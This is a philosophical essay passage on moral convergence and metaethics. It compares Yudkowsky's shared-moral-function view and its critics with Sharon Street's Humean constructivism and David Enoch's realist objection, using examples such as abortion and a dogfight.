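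Yudkowsky thinks Bob and Sally probably share a moral function. He sees much reason to hope that the values of neurologically intact humans overlap, and much reason to doubt that any present disagreement is beyond settling. If he is right, Bob and Sally are both trying to work out what that function implies about abortion, and at least one of them is mistaken. Two Pebblesorters could disagree in the same way about a heap of 1,957 pebbles before either had found its factors.

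Larry D'Anna defended this view in reply to Roko, arguing that whatever makes people care about morality must be a complex adaptation, and so must be pretty much the same in everyone. A complex adaptation such as the eye needs many genes to work together. Because sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, each of those genes has to be very common, or most children would inherit a broken eye. So people who reach different moral conclusions may have the same moral adaptation but have heard different arguments.

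D'Anna added that abortion wasn't a moral dispute, since people disagreed about it only because some were wrong about what souls are made of. Richard told him that he clearly didn't know the strongest arguments against abortion. D'Anna then read one and conceded that he thought its moral reasoning was wrong, not only its facts. He could still say that further argument would remove the error, and another commenter, steven, expected everyone to agree about abortion once they understood all the arguments. Steven thought that a machine that wanted pencils and another that wanted paperclips were a better example of minds with no facts to disagree about.

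The argument from genes supports less than D'Anna needs. All healthy children have much the same capacity to learn a language, but some grow up speaking Finnish and others Tamil, and no amount of discussion will show that one of these is the language they were all trying to speak. Shared moral capacities might similarly produce lasting differences if they depend on upbringing. Psychopaths also seem to lack some of these capacities. Yudkowsky admits that if one of the people dividing the pie is a psychopath, the others may have to settle the matter by bargaining with him.

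Even when two people's functions overlap almost completely, their longest arguments are likely to be about the parts they don't share. Suppose that Bob's and Sally's functions each have 1,000 parts, and that 999 are identical. They will agree that it is wrong to set fire to strangers, so they will never discuss it. The remaining part might concern how much the life of a foetus counts before it can feel anything. A dispute about abortion could depend almost entirely on that part, so Bob and Sally might be unable to settle it even though their functions are 99.9% the same.

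Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the institute where Yudkowsky worked, made the complaint about evidence in ChrisHallquist's discussion. He agreed that Yudkowsky had shown how something like moral realism could be true in a purely physical universe. But Yudkowsky also seemed to believe that it was true, which could be the case if, for example, people's values converged strongly as they learned more and removed contradictions from their thinking. Muehlhauser wrote that this thesis "hasn't really been argued".

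That criticism seems fair. The biology of complex organs makes some overlap likely, and the abandonment of slavery is some evidence that argument can change people, but neither shows how far the process would go. If Bob and Sally would never agree, Yudkowsky could say that one of them isn't talking about what is right, but that is an implausible claim about somebody who has spent years thinking about abortion. Or he could say that "right" covers only what their functions share. Then neither would be correct about abortion, and both would be mistaken to think the question had an answer.

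When Roko asked whose idea of rightness would go into an AI, Yudkowsky answered that he proposed extrapolating humankind's wishes in order to avoid behaving like a jerk, as far as possible, rather than to produce an idea that everyone would accept. That aim is sensible for someone building a powerful machine, but it doesn't settle what Bob and Sally mean.

### Street on contingent values

Sharon Street, whose dilemma for realists concerned the origins of our values, thinks people can live without a guarantee of convergence. On her view, which she calls Humean constructivism, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has this reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values. Facts about reasons are therefore constructed from a person's values.

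This still allows people to be wrong. In "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008), Street describes someone who says she has every reason to get to Rome at once, knows she must buy a ticket to get there, and insists she has no reason to buy one. Street thinks that someone who really made this judgement about the ticket, in full awareness, couldn't also be judging that she had reason to go to Rome. Part of valuing an end is seeing a reason to take the means to it. People seldom contradict themselves so openly, but they often hold values that conflict in ways they haven't noticed, and then some of their judgements about their reasons are false.

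Constructivists who follow Kant hope that this kind of scrutiny will lead every agent to morality, but Street doesn't. She discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people, whose other values fit this aim perfectly, and who has no false beliefs. She accepts that he would have no reason to stop, but adds that he would be very unlike any actual human being, including the actual Caligula, and that the rest of us would have excellent reasons to lock him up.

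In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street argues that we can accept that our deepest values might have been different and still hold them. A comparison with love makes this plausible. A man may know that he would have loved someone else if he had missed a particular train in 1994, but he doesn't conclude that he has no reason to look after his wife now that she is ill. A person needs a reason to give up a value, and the fact that she could have lacked it is such a reason only if she also values having only attachments that she was bound to have.

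Street can therefore admit that the justification is circular without counting this as a flaw. Humans can judge only by human values, and she thinks no one could justify all of those values at once without relying on any values. This answers people who fear that their values are discredited because they are only their own.

Realists object that defining morality by human approval gives the wrong account of conflicts between people. David Enoch argued for this in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Suppose that two friends have a free afternoon, and one wants to play tennis while the other wants to see a film. Neither should insist on her own choice merely because it is hers, so they should toss a coin or take turns. But if one wants to watch a dogfight and the other objects that it is cruel, the one who objects shouldn't offer to toss a coin. Enoch concludes that moral disagreements aren't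 conflicts between preferences, and that a theory which traces them only to people's attitudes wrongly implies that we should treat them as if they were.

Street could reply that tossing a coin is fair when only the friends' own enjoyment is at stake. In the second case the dogs' welfare is also at stake, and a person who values it has no reason to let a coin decide whether the dogs suffer. The rule about compromise is itself something people value, but only within limits. This reply seems to work. The woman's objection is about the dogs, not her feelings about dogfights, just as Yudkowsky's defense of interracial marriage was not a remark about his intuitions.

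But if the friend cares nothing for dogs, his values are consistent, and no amount of reflection on them would lead him to care, Street has to say that he has no reason of his own to stay away. The woman may be right by her own values to hide his car keys or call the police, but on Street's view he isn't making a mistake or failing to respond to any reason. A realist says that the dogs' pain gives him a reason whether or not anything in him responds to it. Many people find this much closer to what they mean when they call a dogfight cruel, though the realist still has to explain how anyone could know about such reasons.
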